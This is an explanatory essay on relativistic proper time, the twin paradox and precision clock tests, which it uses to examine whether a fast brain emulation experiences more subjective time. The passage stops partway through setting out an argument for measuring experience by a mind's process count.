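# Relativistic proper time and the measure of experienced duration

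## Coordinate time, proper time and process count

In the theory of relativity, proper time is the time that an ideal clock measures along its own path through space and time. Physicists contrast it with coordinate time, which is the time between two events in a chosen system of measurement. The two can differ. For example, a traveller who makes a fast enough round trip returns younger than a twin who stayed at home.

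Philosophers similarly ask whether a mind that ran faster than a human brain, and so completed more internal processes in an hour, would also experience more than an hour. The case for more experience has an appealing precedent in relativity. If the traveller's own clock determines how long the journey lasted for the traveller, then perhaps a mind's own processes determine how long its experience lasts. Judging this argument requires three quantities: coordinate time, proper time and a count of processes.

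### Frames and worldlines

Before Einstein, physicists took the time between two events to be fixed. In a Newtonian spacetime, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Being and Becoming in Modern Physics*, it does not depend on point of view, reference frame or observer. An event is something that happens at one place and one moment, such as a spark or a birth. A reference frame is a scheme for giving events positions and times. One can picture it as a lattice of rods with synchronised clocks at every joint, all at rest relative to one another. The clock next to an event gives its time, and the coordinate time between two events is the difference between their clock readings.

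In relativity, a second lattice moving steadily past the first gives different readings for the same events, and neither set of readings is more correct. The textbook chapter *Trekking Through Spacetime* gives an example with three frames, in units where light covers one unit of distance per unit of time. A beacon flashes twice, and a clock on the beacon advances 6 units between the flashes. In the laboratory's frame, the flashes are 10 units apart in time and 8 in space. In the frame of a very fast rocket, they are 20.88 apart in time and 20 in space. The coordinate time between the flashes differs in all three frames, but the square of the time minus the square of the distance is 36 in each (allowing for rounding), which is the square of the 6 units on the beacon's own clock.

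That clock has a worldline, which is its path through space and time. Minkowski introduced the word in *Space and Time*, a 1908 lecture that recast Einstein's theory as geometry. A person asleep in a chair also has a worldline, which runs straight along the time direction in the frame of the room.

Proper time is to a worldline roughly what length is to a road. *Trekking Through Spacetime* compares it to the reading on a car's odometer. The distance a car records on its way to Tokyo depends on its route, so no single reading belongs to Tokyo itself. Similarly, two clocks can part at one event, meet again at another, and show different elapsed times even though both work correctly.

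### The formula

To calculate proper time, cut the worldline into pieces so short that the object's speed hardly changes within any of them. Let dt be the coordinate time that one piece takes in some frame, dx the distance it covers in that frame, and c the speed of light. The proper time dτ for the piece follows from the same subtraction as in the beacon example:

dτ² = dt² − dx²/c²

An object moving at speed v covers the distance dx = v·dt. Substituting this and taking the square root gives

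dτ = dt·√(1 − v²/c²)

The total proper time τ is the sum of all the pieces. For an object at rest in the frame, the square root equals 1, so proper time equals coordinate time. At everyday speeds, the square root is so close to 1 that nobody notices the difference. It is 0.6 at 0.8 of the speed of light and shrinks towards zero as v approaches c. Some cosmic rays move so fast that they could cross the galaxy in 30 seconds of proper time, while 100,000 years passed on Earth.

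Observers in different frames put different values of dt and v into the formula but get the same proper time τ. Ashby and Patla (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Time on Mars with Lunar and Terrestrial Clocks*, note that an observer moving with a clock can directly measure only proper time. Measuring coordinate time requires a system of clocks and a convention for synchronising them.

The formula holds where gravity is negligible. Gravity adds an effect of its own: a clock deep in a gravitational field accumulates less proper time than a clock higher up. For weak gravity and modest speeds, Ashby and Patla use an approximation that combines the two effects:

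dτ ≈ dt·(1 + Φ/c² − v²/2c²)

Here Φ is the gravitational potential, which is negative and becomes more negative closer to a mass. According to *Putting Einstein to the Test*, from the US standards institute NIST, clocks aboard GPS satellites lose 7 microseconds a day because of their speed and gain 45 because of the weaker gravity, so they gain 38 microseconds a day relative to clocks on the ground.

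Ashby and Patla calculate that clocks on Mars gain an average of 477 microseconds a day on clocks on Earth, mainly because Mars is farther from the Sun. NIST's *What Time Is It on Mars?* points out that an atomic clock on the Martian surface would tick just as it does on Earth. Someone travelling with the clock would therefore notice the difference only by comparing it with a clock on Earth.

### The returning twin

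The best-known illustration involves a pair of twins. In the lecture notes *The Twin Paradox*, Jill flies away from her brother Jack at 0.8 of the speed of light, turns round after three years by her own clock, and flies back at the same speed for another three. If Jack waits on Earth, and we ignore Earth's gravity and its slow motion round the Sun, each leg takes 5 years and covers 4 light-years in his frame. Jill's proper time for one leg is therefore √(5² − 4²) = 3 years, or equally 5 × 0.6. For the round trip, she ages 6 years and Jack ages 10.

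The result does not depend on using Jack's frame. *Trekking Through Spacetime* repeats the calculation in the frame of the outbound ship, imagined as coasting on after Jill turns back. In that frame, 16⅔ years pass between departure and reunion. Earth recedes at 0.8 of light speed throughout, so Jack ages 16⅔ × 0.6 = 10 years. Jill is at rest for 3 years, then chases Earth for 13⅔ years at almost 0.98 of light speed, during which she ages 3 more. The coordinate time is 16⅔ years instead of 10, but Jack still ages 10 years and Jill 6.

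Jill returns younger than Jack because her worldline has a bend and his is straight. Newcomers often object that motion is relative, so from Jill's side Earth rushes off and comes back, and Jack should be the younger one. *Trip to Canopus*, a companion chapter to *Trekking Through Spacetime*, answers with two drivers who go from Laredo, Texas, to Duluth, Minnesota. One drives 2,000 kilometres straight north, and the other drives 2,800 kilometres by way of Cincinnati. Each can fairly say that the other's road veered away from theirs at the start, but a map shows that only the Cincinnati route has a bend. The bent road is longer, but the minus sign in the formula for proper time gives the bent worldline less proper time. Far from any gravitating mass, the straight worldline between two events has more proper time than any other.

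The bend also explains Jack's missing years when they are counted from Jill's side. Earth's clock runs slow in the frame of the outbound ship and has reached only year 1.8 when Jill turns round. It also runs slow in the frame of the inbound ship and advances another 1.8 years before she lands. This adds up to 3.6 of the 10 years that pass on Earth. The other 6.4 come from Jill's change of frame, because at the moment of the turn it is year 1.8 on Earth in the outbound frame and year 8.2 in the inbound frame. Jack never changes frame, and no clock jumps by 6.4 years. If Jill doubled the length of each leg and fired her engines exactly as before, the age gap would double from 4 years to 8, so the force of the turn does not set the size of the gap.

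### Counting processes

Clocks work by counting. The *Mise en pratique for the definition of the second in the SI* (2019), from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), gives the official definition of a second as the duration of 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular radiation from undisturbed caesium atoms. It adds that the second is a unit of proper time, valid in a small region that shares the atom's motion. Caesium suits the purpose because its frequency is the same for every undisturbed atom. Most processes are less steady, and some run at a rate that people can set.

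A metronome is one of these. Set it to 60 beats a minute for five minutes, then slide the weight down so that it beats 120 times a minute for five more. It will have made 300 beats and then 600, which is 900 in all, and ten minutes will have passed on any good clock beside it. The total of 900 is the metronome's process count, N: the number of its own internal steps that a system completes between two events. The process rate, r, is the number of steps per unit of proper time. To get the count, multiply the rate by the proper time for each short stretch and add up the results:

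N = ∫ r dτ

If the rate is constant, this is N = rτ. The number depends on what one counts as a step. Someone who counted bars of four beats would get 225 instead of 900, but the second half would still have twice the count of the first.

If each twin carries a metronome set to 60 beats per minute, Jack's makes about 316 million beats by the reunion and Jill's about 189 million. The rates are equal, so the difference comes from proper time. If Jill's were set to 100 instead, it would make the same 316 million beats as Jack's, but she would still age only 6 years. The same total can therefore come from different combinations of r and τ. Observers in every frame agree on each metronome's total, because each beat is an event on its worldline and they all count the same beats between departure and reunion.

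For a brain, the steps might be the firings of nerve cells, updates in perception, or thoughts. Biology limits how much a brain's process rate can vary. The rate could vary far more in an emulation, a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain. The argument assumes, without proof, that such a program would be conscious. Running the same program on faster hardware increases r, a change known as a speedup. *Welfare and Felt Duration*, a 2025 article by the Oxford philosopher Mogensen, cites estimates that electronic circuits can signal millions of times faster than nerve cells. An emulation might then fit the experience of many lifetimes into a few hours. Even at a speedup of a thousand, a machine standing on a desk would get through nearly 42 days' worth of a brain's steps in one hour, and that hour would be the proper time of both the machine and the desk.

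With an ordinary brain's rate set at 1, the quantities for the twins' ten-year separation are as follows.

| System | Coordinate time, Earth's frame (years) | Proper time (years) | Process rate | Process count (years' worth of an ordinary brain's steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack's brain | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Jill's brain | 10 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Emulation on Earth | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Emulation on Jill's ship | 10 | 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 |

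The dispute is over which column gives the length of an experience. On one view, the emulation on Earth lives through 10,000 years of subjective time, meaning experienced duration that varies with process count. On a rival view, it lives through ten years that contain far more processes than usual.

### Felt and judged duration

"Experienced duration" can mean either judged duration, which is how much time a person believes has passed, or felt duration, which is how long an experience feels while the person is having it. A student who watches the clock during a dull lecture knows throughout how many minutes have passed and could state the lecture's length correctly afterwards, but the lecture still feels long.

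Psychologists have some evidence that the two are separate. Mogensen (2023), in the working-paper version of *Welfare and Felt Duration*, cites research in which people with depression reported that time passed slowly for them, although their estimates of duration did not differ significantly from other people's. The distinction also matters for judging how bad a pain is. Mogensen argues that someone whose pain lasts six minutes is no better off for believing, then and ever after, that it lasted five. So if the length of an experience matters, the relevant length can't be merely what the person believes it to be.

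Felt duration is harder to apply to an emulation than to a student. The student's hour drags by comparison with other hours. An emulation that had always run at a thousand times human speed would have no slower life to compare with, so time would presumably seem to it to pass neither quickly nor slowly. Mogensen therefore suggests finding whatever changes in a person's psychology when time seems to drag or fly, and then asking whether its normal level differs between kinds of mind. Process rate may or may not turn out to be what matters. Those who equate a high process count with long felt duration have to argue for it, because the two are not the same by definition.

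### The question

The twin case gives a good reason to move from coordinate time to proper time. Mogensen argues that a pain can still have an objective duration under relativity, because we can take its duration to be the proper time along the sufferer's worldline. Observers in different frames disagree about how long the pain lasted in coordinate time, but they all agree on this proper time. It is a further question whether the move to proper time also justifies a move from proper time to process count.

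The case for replacing coordinate time with proper time does not automatically support replacing proper time with process count. Coordinate time was unsuitable because it changes with the choice of frame. Proper time does not, so process count isn't needed to fix that problem. Anyone using relativity as a precedent would have to identify something else that made proper time the right measure for Jill, then show that process count has it to a greater degree. The natural candidate is that proper time is Jill's own time. That could mean that it belongs to her path through spacetime, regardless of what happens inside her, or that her heartbeat and thoughts proceed at its rate. A mind that thinks faster has a claim to more time only on the second reading.

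## Why a traveller's body and brain keep proper time

Physicists expect Jill's heartbeat and thoughts to proceed at the rate of her proper time, even though the formula for proper time describes an ideal clock and a brain keeps time rather badly. They base this on a general argument that covers everything aboard her ship and on many decades of measurements on atoms and particles.

### The argument from the relativity principle

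In *The Theory of Relativity*, a lecture given in Zurich, Einstein (1911) introduced the relativity principle by imagining two physicists, each with a fully equipped laboratory. One laboratory stands in an open field, and the other is in a railway carriage travelling at constant velocity without shaking. According to the principle, both physicists will discover exactly the same laws of nature. So no experiment done entirely inside the carriage can reveal how fast it is going, or whether it is moving at all.

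Before Jill leaves Earth, her heart beats 70 times for each minute on her wristwatch. On the outbound leg her ship coasts at 0.8 of the speed of light, and in Earth's frame her watch runs at 0.6 of its usual rate. If her body slowed only to 0.8 of its usual rate, her heart would beat 70 × 0.8/0.6, or about 93, times for each minute on the watch. If her body didn't slow at all, her heart would beat about 117 times. In either case, Jill could tell that the ship was moving by taking her pulse, without looking outside. With a table of pulse rates for different speeds, she could also work out how fast it was going.

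Under the relativity principle, a traveller cannot detect her ship's uniform motion from inside it. Her heart must therefore slow by the same factor as her watch, so that she still counts 70 beats to the minute. Her brain must slow by that factor too. Otherwise the second hand would seem to her to move too fast or too slowly, and she could detect the ship's motion by looking at her wrist.

This argument assumes only that a brain obeys the same physical laws on the ship as on Earth, so it holds however brains work. It also explains why Jill feels no slowing. In the ship's frame, she is at rest and her brain works normally. The factor of 0.6 appears only when someone compares her processes with time in Earth's frame.

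Steady motion therefore leaves Jill's process rate unchanged. This does not make her brain a good clock, because sleep or a fever may change its process rate on Earth and would do the same on the ship.

### Einstein's organism in a box

Einstein applied the argument to living things in the same lecture. He imagined a clock that flies off at nearly the speed of light, reverses and comes back with its hands barely moved. *The Theory of Relativity* then extends the result to any closed physical system, meaning one undisturbed by outside influences.

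Einstein's example was a living organism in a box. After a flight of any length, the organism could return "in a scarcely altered condition", while similar organisms that had stayed behind had long since given way to new generations. He added that the long journey would be a mere instant for the traveller if it moved at nearly the speed of light. Reichenberger (2018) gives the passage in German and English in *The Clock Paradox*, a study of the early debate.

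Those are two different claims. The first concerns the organism's physical state and follows from the relativity principle. The second could mean only that little proper time passed. If it also means that the journey would seem short to the organism, it needs a further premise about experience.

Paul Langevin made a similar point about human observers in April 1911, and Hermann Weyl later compared human life processes to a clock. According to Reichenberger, Weyl was probably the first to tell the story with twins.

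### Tests of motion

If the argument is correct, moving clocks should lose time by the amount the formula gives, whatever their mechanism. Herbert Ives and G. R. Stilwell first directly measured this amount in 1938, using light from fast-moving hydrogen.

In 1971 Joseph Hafele and Richard Keating tested the effect on whole clocks. They flew four caesium clocks round the world on commercial airliners, once eastward and once westward, and then compared them with clocks at the US Naval Observatory. The direction matters because the ground moves as Earth rotates. In a frame that does not rotate with Earth, an eastbound plane moves faster than the ground and a westbound plane moves more slowly, so an eastbound clock should lose time through its motion and a westbound clock should gain time. Both should also gain time from being high up. The figures below are in nanoseconds (billionths of a second),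 relative to the clocks on the ground.

| Flight | Predicted effect of motion | Predicted effect of height | Predicted total | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastward | −184 | +144 | −40 ± 23 | −59 ± 10 |
| Westward | +96 | +179 | +275 ± 21 | +273 ± 7 |

Both measurements fall within the uncertainty of the predictions. The experiment also resembled the situation of the twins, since the clocks travelled and returned to be compared with clocks that had stayed behind. But the test was coarse, because the effects were tiny and the clocks' rates drifted in flight.

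A 1977 experiment by Bailey and colleagues at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, measured a far larger effect in muons, which are unstable particles similar to electrons but heavier. A muon at rest decays after 2.2 microseconds on average, so a large group of muons acts as a clock, because the fraction still left shows how much proper time has passed. The team stored muons in a ring 14 metres across, at 0.9994 of the speed of light. At that speed, the formula predicts that they live about 29.3 times as long in the laboratory's frame. Their measured average lifetime was 64.4 microseconds, which agrees with the prediction to about one part in a thousand. An average muon completed about 440 laps of the ring, compared with the 15 or so it would have completed without time dilation.

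The muons also support the second prediction, that the mechanism does not matter. A muon decays through the weak nuclear force, whereas an atomic clock depends on the electromagnetic behaviour of electrons in atoms, yet the same formula correctly predicts how much each slows. Nerve cells run on chemistry, which also consists of electromagnetic interactions between electrons and nuclei. A brain could therefore slow by a different factor only if it broke the laws that hold for the atoms it is made of.

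Modern optical clocks, which count the far faster oscillations of visible or near-visible light, allow much finer tests. Nosske, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2026), in *Test of gravitational redshift by optical clocks at different latitudes*, cite comparisons of these clocks that limit any error in the predicted effect of motion to about two parts in 100 million.

### Acceleration and the clock hypothesis

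The relativity principle as Einstein stated it covers only steady motion, and Jill's ship does not move steadily when it turns around. The formula for proper time handles the turn by treating the clock at each moment as if it were coasting at its current speed. This relies on the clock hypothesis, the assumption that acceleration has no effect of its own on a clock's rate.

The CERN muons tested it severely, because moving round a ring meant they were constantly accelerating towards its centre, at about 10¹⁸ g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity at Earth's surface. The calculation that gave 29.3 used the muons' speed and ignored their acceleration, and it was still right to about one part in a thousand. If acceleration had an effect proportional to its strength, the effect on a muon at 1 g could be no more than a few parts in 10²¹.

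A muon has no known parts that acceleration could bend or break, but most clocks have such parts. The pendulum clock is the standard example of a clock that fails to keep proper time. Its rate is proportional to the square root of the apparent gravity, so it would run at twice its normal rate in a rocket accelerating at 4 g and would not swing at all in a coasting one. At the top of a 400-metre tower, an atomic clock gains about 4 nanoseconds a day on an identical clock at the bottom, whereas a pendulum clock loses about 5 seconds a day because gravity is slightly weaker there.

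This doesn't contradict relativity, because a pendulum clock is not a closed system in Einstein's sense. Earth's pull is part of its mechanism, and that part stays behind when the pendulum is taken aboard a rocket.

A real clock keeps proper time well only if the forces that hold it together and drive it are much stronger than the disturbance from acceleration. Atoms easily meet this condition at any acceleration a person could survive, but brains meet it only when the acceleration is gentle. At several g from head to foot, the heart cannot pump enough blood up to the brain, and people faint. Hundreds of g, sustained for more than a moment, would crush the brain and stop its processes, while an ideal clock beside it would keep recording proper time.

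The sudden turn in the twin story is therefore a simplification, and no traveller could survive it. To reverse from 0.8 of the speed of light in one direction to 0.8 in the other within a day of her own time, Jill would have to endure nearly 800 g. At a comfortable 1 g, the turn would take her a little over two years. Her weight would then feel the same as on Earth, and there would be no reason for her brain to work differently. A real itinerary would have to include those years, but the formula still applies to them.

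### Tests of height

If a watch and a brain responded differently to height in a gravitational field, a climber sealed in a room with sea-level air could work out the altitude by comparing pulse and watch. Physicists assume that no such experiment would work, a principle they call local position invariance. They test it by checking whether the rates of clocks at different heights differ by the amount general relativity predicts.

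The Hafele–Keating flights combined the effects of height and motion on clocks. In 1978, Iijima and Fujiwara isolated the effect of height. According to OpenCurriculum's *Relativity and Magnetism*, they kept identical atomic clocks at rest at the top and bottom of a mountain near Tokyo, and the clock at the top ran faster.

Nosske and colleagues carried out the most precise test on the ground so far. They first compared two optical clocks side by side in Braunschweig, in northern Germany, one using strontium atoms and the other a single ytterbium ion. In 2024 they took the strontium clock to Garching, near Munich, about 400 metres higher, and compared the two again through 940 kilometres of optical fibre. They then brought the strontium clock back and repeated the first comparison to check that the clock itself had not changed.

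Garching is also nearer the equator, so Earth's rotation carries it at about 310 metres per second, compared with 285 for Braunschweig. The clock in Garching should therefore gain 11 nanoseconds a day through weaker gravity and lose 7.2 through its greater speed. The predicted net gain was 3.7723 nanoseconds a day, and the measured gain was 3.7728, which agrees within the uncertainties. Because other experiments had already measured the effect of motion precisely, the team could subtract it and test the gravitational effect alone. The result matched general relativity with an uncertainty of about 5 parts in 100,000.

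The previous best result on the ground, from clocks in the Tokyo Skytree tower, had an uncertainty of 9 parts in 100,000. The best result overall still comes from clocks on Galileo navigation satellites, with an uncertainty of 2.5 parts in 100,000. Those satellites follow elongated orbits, so their clocks speed up as they rise and slow down as they fall.

A European mission called ACES should do considerably better. According to ESA's *ACES Atomic Clock Ensemble in Space*, it reached the International Space Station in April 2025 and was due to begin two years of science after six months of preparation. The preparation took longer than planned. The main clock, PHARAO, measures time with laser-cooled caesium atoms. *PHARAO*, published by the French space agency CNES in October 2026, reports that the clock's in-flight tests ended in late June 2026 and included eight months of continuous comparison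 with clocks on the ground. The clock is precise enough to register a one-metre change in height. The Balzan Foundation (2025) reported that a second clock on board, a hydrogen maser, had produced no signal despite several attempts to start it.

The mission is designed to test the gravitational effect to about one part in a million, about 25 times more precisely than the Galileo satellites did. In *ACES*, a talk on behalf of the mission team, Lilley showed 20 days of measurements from orbit but no limit yet on departures from general relativity, and said that reaching the target would take many more runs. In September 2026, *Determination of Physical Height Differences from Time Transfer via the ACES Mission* (2026) still relied on simulated observations because operational data were not available.

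### From clocks to ageing and experience

No experiment has measured time dilation in the ageing of a living thing. It would be hard to do because the effect is so small, even on the space station. The station moves at about 7.7 kilometres per second, which makes an astronaut age 28 microseconds less a day than someone on the ground. Weaker gravity offsets about 4 microseconds of this, based on Lilley's figure for the effect of height. Over a six-month stay, the astronaut ages about 4.4 milliseconds less than people on Earth. The gap between one heartbeat and the next commonly varies by more than that. An astronaut would have to stay in orbit for more than a century to fall one second behind.

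Asking returning astronauts how long the trip had felt would not reveal the difference either, because weightlessness, confinement and a busy schedule could each affect the answer far more than a few milliseconds would. The claim that Jill's brain ages six years is therefore an inference from the relativity principle and from tests on the kinds of matter that brains contain. The inference is strong, since it would fail only if living tissue broke laws that its atoms obey.

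To conclude that Jill also experiences only six years, we must also assume that experience depends on processes in the brain. Clocks cannot establish this. Suppose that her brain went through six years of processes while her experience kept pace with the ten years on Earth. Her diary would contain nothing unusual, because her brain controls the hand that writes it. The relativity principle would rule this case out only if it covered experience as well as physical processes. Most people who discuss the twins take the assumption for granted, although the philosopher Henri Bergson rejected inferring lived time from clock readings.

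Luise Lange, a German mathematician and physicist, defended relativity against its critics in the 1920s. According to Reichenberger, she insisted that an "observer" in relativity refers to clocks, measuring rods and calculation, and that the theory does not imply that sense perception depends on motion. In 1927 she wrote that whether two travellers experience different durations between meetings was still an open question, because nobody had given a complete proof. Experiments have since settled the part that concerns clocks.

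Even if we accept the premise, the twins' case cannot show which physical quantity determines how long an experience lasts. Both brains run at the ordinary rate, so for each twin, measuring experience by process count gives the same answer as measuring it by proper time.

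## The case for measuring experience by a mind's own processes

To tell the two measures apart, we need a mind whose processes run at a different rate from an ordinary brain's. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) imagine one in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Technicians cut a brain into thin slices and scan them finely enough to record every neuron and connection. They combine this map with a theory of how each type of neuron works, and a powerful computer runs the result. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call the running program an upload (another word for an emulation) and suppose for the sake of argument that it could be conscious.

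### The upload and the falling mug

Suppose a computer runs an upload, a software copy of a human brain, at 1,000 times the speed of the original, and the upload watches a room through a video camera. If somebody drops a coffee mug, the upload sees it fall slowly and has time to finish the morning newspaper and send a few emails before the mug lands. A mug takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, and in that time the upload gets through as many steps as a human brain does in six and a half minutes. For every second of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky call objective time, the upload has about 17 minutes of subjective time. They think a millionfold speedup is also physically possible, and a subjective year would then take 31 seconds.

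The example is persuasive because the upload reads one story after another, forms opinions about them and writes to people, with each step building on the last. Anyone who thinks it lived through only 0.4 seconds has to accept that the experience of reading a whole newspaper can be as short as a person's experience of reading a word or two.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish subjective time from a mistaken sense of time. A person may believe that it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two, or a stimulant may make their thoughts race so that more time seems to have passed than has. They suspect that the brain's basic neural computations run at about their usual speed even on cocaine, and that the drug makes the brain switch between thoughts more quickly. It then has more thoughts but spends less subjective time on each, so the total hardly changes.

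Proponents of this measure count steps more basic than thoughts, because counting thoughts would give the cocaine user extra subjective time. For an emulation, the exact choice of step makes no difference, because a faster computer speeds up every step of the program by the same factor. The choice does matter when comparing different kinds of brain. In *Sentience and clock speed*, an online discussion of the mug passage, Tomasik (2011) quoted theoretical estimates that a mouse's neurons fire 6.18 times a second on average and a human's 1.68 times. If firings were the right steps, a mouse would experience about 3.7 hours for each of ours. Tomasik doubted that average firing rate was a good guide to the rate of experience.

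### A principle without an argument

Bostrom and Yudkowsky then propose a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, which holds that wherever the length of an experience matters morally in its own right, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They say that they formulate the principle but do not argue for it. They use it to illustrate the kind of claim that ethics would need if fast minds existed, for instance to decide how long an upload's prison sentence should be. Familiar moral rules give little help, because the rate of subjective time hardly varies among humans.

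The principle also leaves open the earlier question of how much subjective duration an upload has. One could agree that subjective duration should be counted and still deny that a thousandfold speedup makes an experience a thousand times longer. Only the mug example supports the claim that it does.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) apply the principle in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They expect digital minds with humanlike abilities to think at least thousands of times faster than people. If such a mind experiences thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, they write, subjective time seems to be the right measure of how much well-being it gains from living longer. They cite the published version of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter for this, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky chose not to defend the principle there.

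Shulman and Bostrom note that faster hardware costs money and that, at modest speeds, a mind could roughly double its speed by doubling its spending. This suggests an argument for measuring experience by a mind's own processes. If an emulation will shut down in a year and wants to write a novel that would take a human ten years, it has an excellent reason to pay for a tenfold speedup. The example shows that processes matter to a mind with plans. It is weaker evidence about experienced duration, because the emulation may only want the novel, and someone with a headache has no comparable reason to want more processing steps.

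For pain, defenders of subjective time usually appeal to intuition. *Draft Amnesty Week response to Mogenson on subjective time*, an outline for a master's thesis, asks readers to imagine a drug that puts them into "bullet time", with the world crawling past as it does in slow-motion film scenes. Most people, its author expects, would think that a pain in this state was worse for them than a pain of the same clock length in normal life. The outline also proposes a formula to capture the intuition. Normally, to find the total badness of a pain, we would add up its badness w at each moment over time. The proposal is to add it up over the sufferer's cognitive processing instead. In the notation used earlier, this replaces ∫ w dτ with

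∫ w dN = ∫ w r dτ

An hour-long headache of constant strength would then be 1,000 times as bad for an emulation at a speedup of 1,000. On this view, well-being belongs to a subject, and the subject is the stream of cognitive processing, so a pain matters in proportion to how much of it that stream processes. Yet the outline concedes that the most obvious reason to mind a longer headache, that there are more moments of it to add up, favours clock time. *The subject in subjective time*, which also defends the view, criticises the common argument that we should measure time subjectively because we already measure happiness that way. It objects that this argument skips the question of how much experience there is and does not explain what subjective time consists of.

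### Wall-clock time multiplied by speed

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) gives the most exact statement of the view. It lists several ways in which there could be more or less conscious experience, such as the number of conscious individuals and the number of times one of them repeats an experience. Another is duration, which it equates with "wall-clock time × speed of computation". If a computer runs the same program twice as fast, the wall-clock time halves, so the subject has the same amount of experience. Bostrom and Shulman offer this tentatively, as one of many propositions that they find plausible but do not officially endorse.

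In a relativistic world, we need to specify which clock measures the elapsed time. Suppose an emulation with a speedup of 1,000 travels on Jill's ship. Clocks on Earth record 10 years between departure and return, and multiplying by the speedup gives 10,000 years. In the frame of the outbound ship, the trip takes 16⅔ years, which gives 16,667. But in every frame, the emulation completes only 6,000 years' worth of an ordinary brain's steps.

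The error comes from multiplying a time in one frame by a speed in another. The figure of 1,000 is the emulation's speed according to a clock beside it. In Earth's frame, time dilation slows the emulation along with everything else on board, so its average speed there is only 600 times that of a brain on Earth. With matching factors, the product comes out the same each time:

| Where the clocks are | Length of trip (years) | Average speed (ordinary brain at rest there = 1) | Product (years) |
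|---|---|---|---|
| At rest with Earth | 10 | 600 | 6,000 |
| At rest with the outbound ship | 16⅔ | 360 | 6,000 |
| Beside the emulation | 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 |

The last row is the natural one to use. Engineers rate a processor by its steps per second on a clock that stays with it, and the time on that clock is proper time. Call the subjective time S, the emulation's process rate r, and an ordinary brain's rate r₀. Bostrom and Shulman's product then becomes

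S = τ × r/r₀

This is the process count converted into years of ordinary human life. On this view, proper time is only one of the two factors that determine how long an experience lasts.

### Lewis's personal time

Philosophers had a model of time measured by processes long before anyone applied it to emulations. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) wanted to show that stories about time machines need not contradict themselves. A traveller in such a story might spend an hour in the machine and step out a century later, so Lewis had to explain how the same departure and arrival could be both an hour and a century apart.

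Lewis answered by separating external time, which he also called time itself, from the traveller's personal time. Personal time is roughly what the traveller's wristwatch measures. But a watch can run slow without its wearer being a time traveller, so Lewis gave a better definition based on the pattern of a life. In an ordinary life, infancy comes first and old age last, and memories accumulate, food digests and hair grows at familiar rates in external time. A time traveller's life does not fit this pattern when we arrange it by external time. Personal time is the one assignment of times to the stages of that life that restores the pattern, apart from the choice of where to start counting.

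Lewis compared personal time to distance along a winding mountain railway. A place two miles due east may be nine miles down the line. The nine miles are real, but they do not require an extra dimension of space, and personal time does not require an extra dimension of time. He added that personal time "isn't really time", but plays the part in a time traveller's life that time plays in everyone else's.

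Relativity complicates the external half of Lewis's distinction between personal and external time. Wasserman (2026), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, a review of Lewis's paper after fifty years, notes that on the standard interpretation there is no single external time from which a traveller's personal time could differ. In the twins' case, there are only two different proper times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel* (2013) nevertheless counts such a round trip as time travel, though it does not count sleep, a coma or a few centuries in a freezer. Experience can still be measured by personal time without external time, but it is harder to decide which of a traveller's processes set personal time.

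In *Paradoxes of Time Travel to the Future*, Bernstein reads Lewisian personal time as nothing more than the speed and apparent direction of the traveller's bodily processes, compared with the rest of the world. She objects that a person who slowed her body tenfold would then count as a time traveller, when she would really just be ageing more slowly. Wasserman raises a similar problem about Captain America, the comic-book hero who spends nearly 70 years frozen in Arctic ice and wakes up hardly changed.

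In a 1977 letter that both philosophers quote, Lewis doubted that freezing changes personal time at all. He wrote that it slows some processes more than others and leaves the basic atomic ones unchanged. Wasserman suggests that a real time machine, unlike a freezer, would slow every physical process. Jill's ship meets that test as described in Earth's frame, but a fast emulation does not, because the program speeds up while the atoms in the chips behave as usual.

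Applied literally, Lewis's published definition can still give the emulation 1,000 hours of personal time for one hour on the desk, if we assign times to its mental events so that memories build up and plans mature at the usual human rates. But this ignores the machine's atoms, which undergo only an hour's worth of change. To get the larger figure, we have to decide that mental processes set personal time and physical ones do not.

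*Personal Time and Transmigration Time Travel* (2024), a paper about stories in which a mind travels without its body, considers a definition of just this kind. It fixes personal time by mental regularities alone. Memory is not enough by itself, because people form few new memories while they sleep, but other mental activity continues through the night. The paper also considers a different repair, on which personal time is whatever a good wristwatch would read if it stayed with the traveller throughout, and suggests that this captures what Lewis intended. In Jill's case, the two definitions agree:

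| Case | A good wristwatch kept alongside | Mental regularities alone |
|---|---|---|
| Jill's round trip | 6 years | 6 years |
| Captain America in the ice | Nearly 70 years | Almost nothing |
| Emulation at a speedup of 1,000, for an hour | 1 hour | 1,000 hours |

Lewis's model therefore shows that one can define a time from a mind's own processes without contradiction. Lewis was not writing about how long experience lasts, and his model does not establish that it lasts as long as that time.

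### The argument from relativity

The comparison with relativity appears mostly in informal discussions. In the thread that Tomasik began, a participant, DanielLC, suggested bringing in special relativity because total subjective time, unlike total coordinate time, is the same in every reference frame. Tomasik replied that the contrast between an AI and a human was "orthogonal" to relativity. On the separate question of whether a human matters less when running slowly relative to some other frame, Tomasik thought it clear that only subjective time matters, because time is relevant only for what a brain can do in it, and a slower brain can do less. That reasoning does not depend on reference frames and would apply equally to a fast computer.

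*The pen and paper argument against computational functionalism*, a post by Vasco on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents an argument against the view that running the right program is enough for consciousness. If that view were true, someone could produce one second of your experience by working through the program by hand for a thousand years. A commenter named Toby didn't find this strange. He pointed out that if a person travels on a ship close to the speed of light, every process in their brain slows down, yet they remain conscious.

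Vasco answered that nothing slows down in the traveller's own frame. The comparison would work only if the brain's processes slowed as measured by a clock travelling with it, as they do in a frozen brain, which Vasco does not think is conscious. Toby replied that Earth's frame is equally valid. Both were right about the physics. The ship example shows that a mind can be slow by someone else's clock and still be conscious. But Jill's processes run at a constant rate by her own clock, whereas the handwritten calculation runs about 30 billion times slower than a brain.

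From these pieces, we can put together an argument for the process-count view:

1. The coordinate time between two events does not determine how much a traveller lives through between them.
2. The traveller's own processes determine it: the further they advance, the more the traveller lives through, in proportion.
3. Whatever determines this for a traveller also determines it for a conscious emulation.
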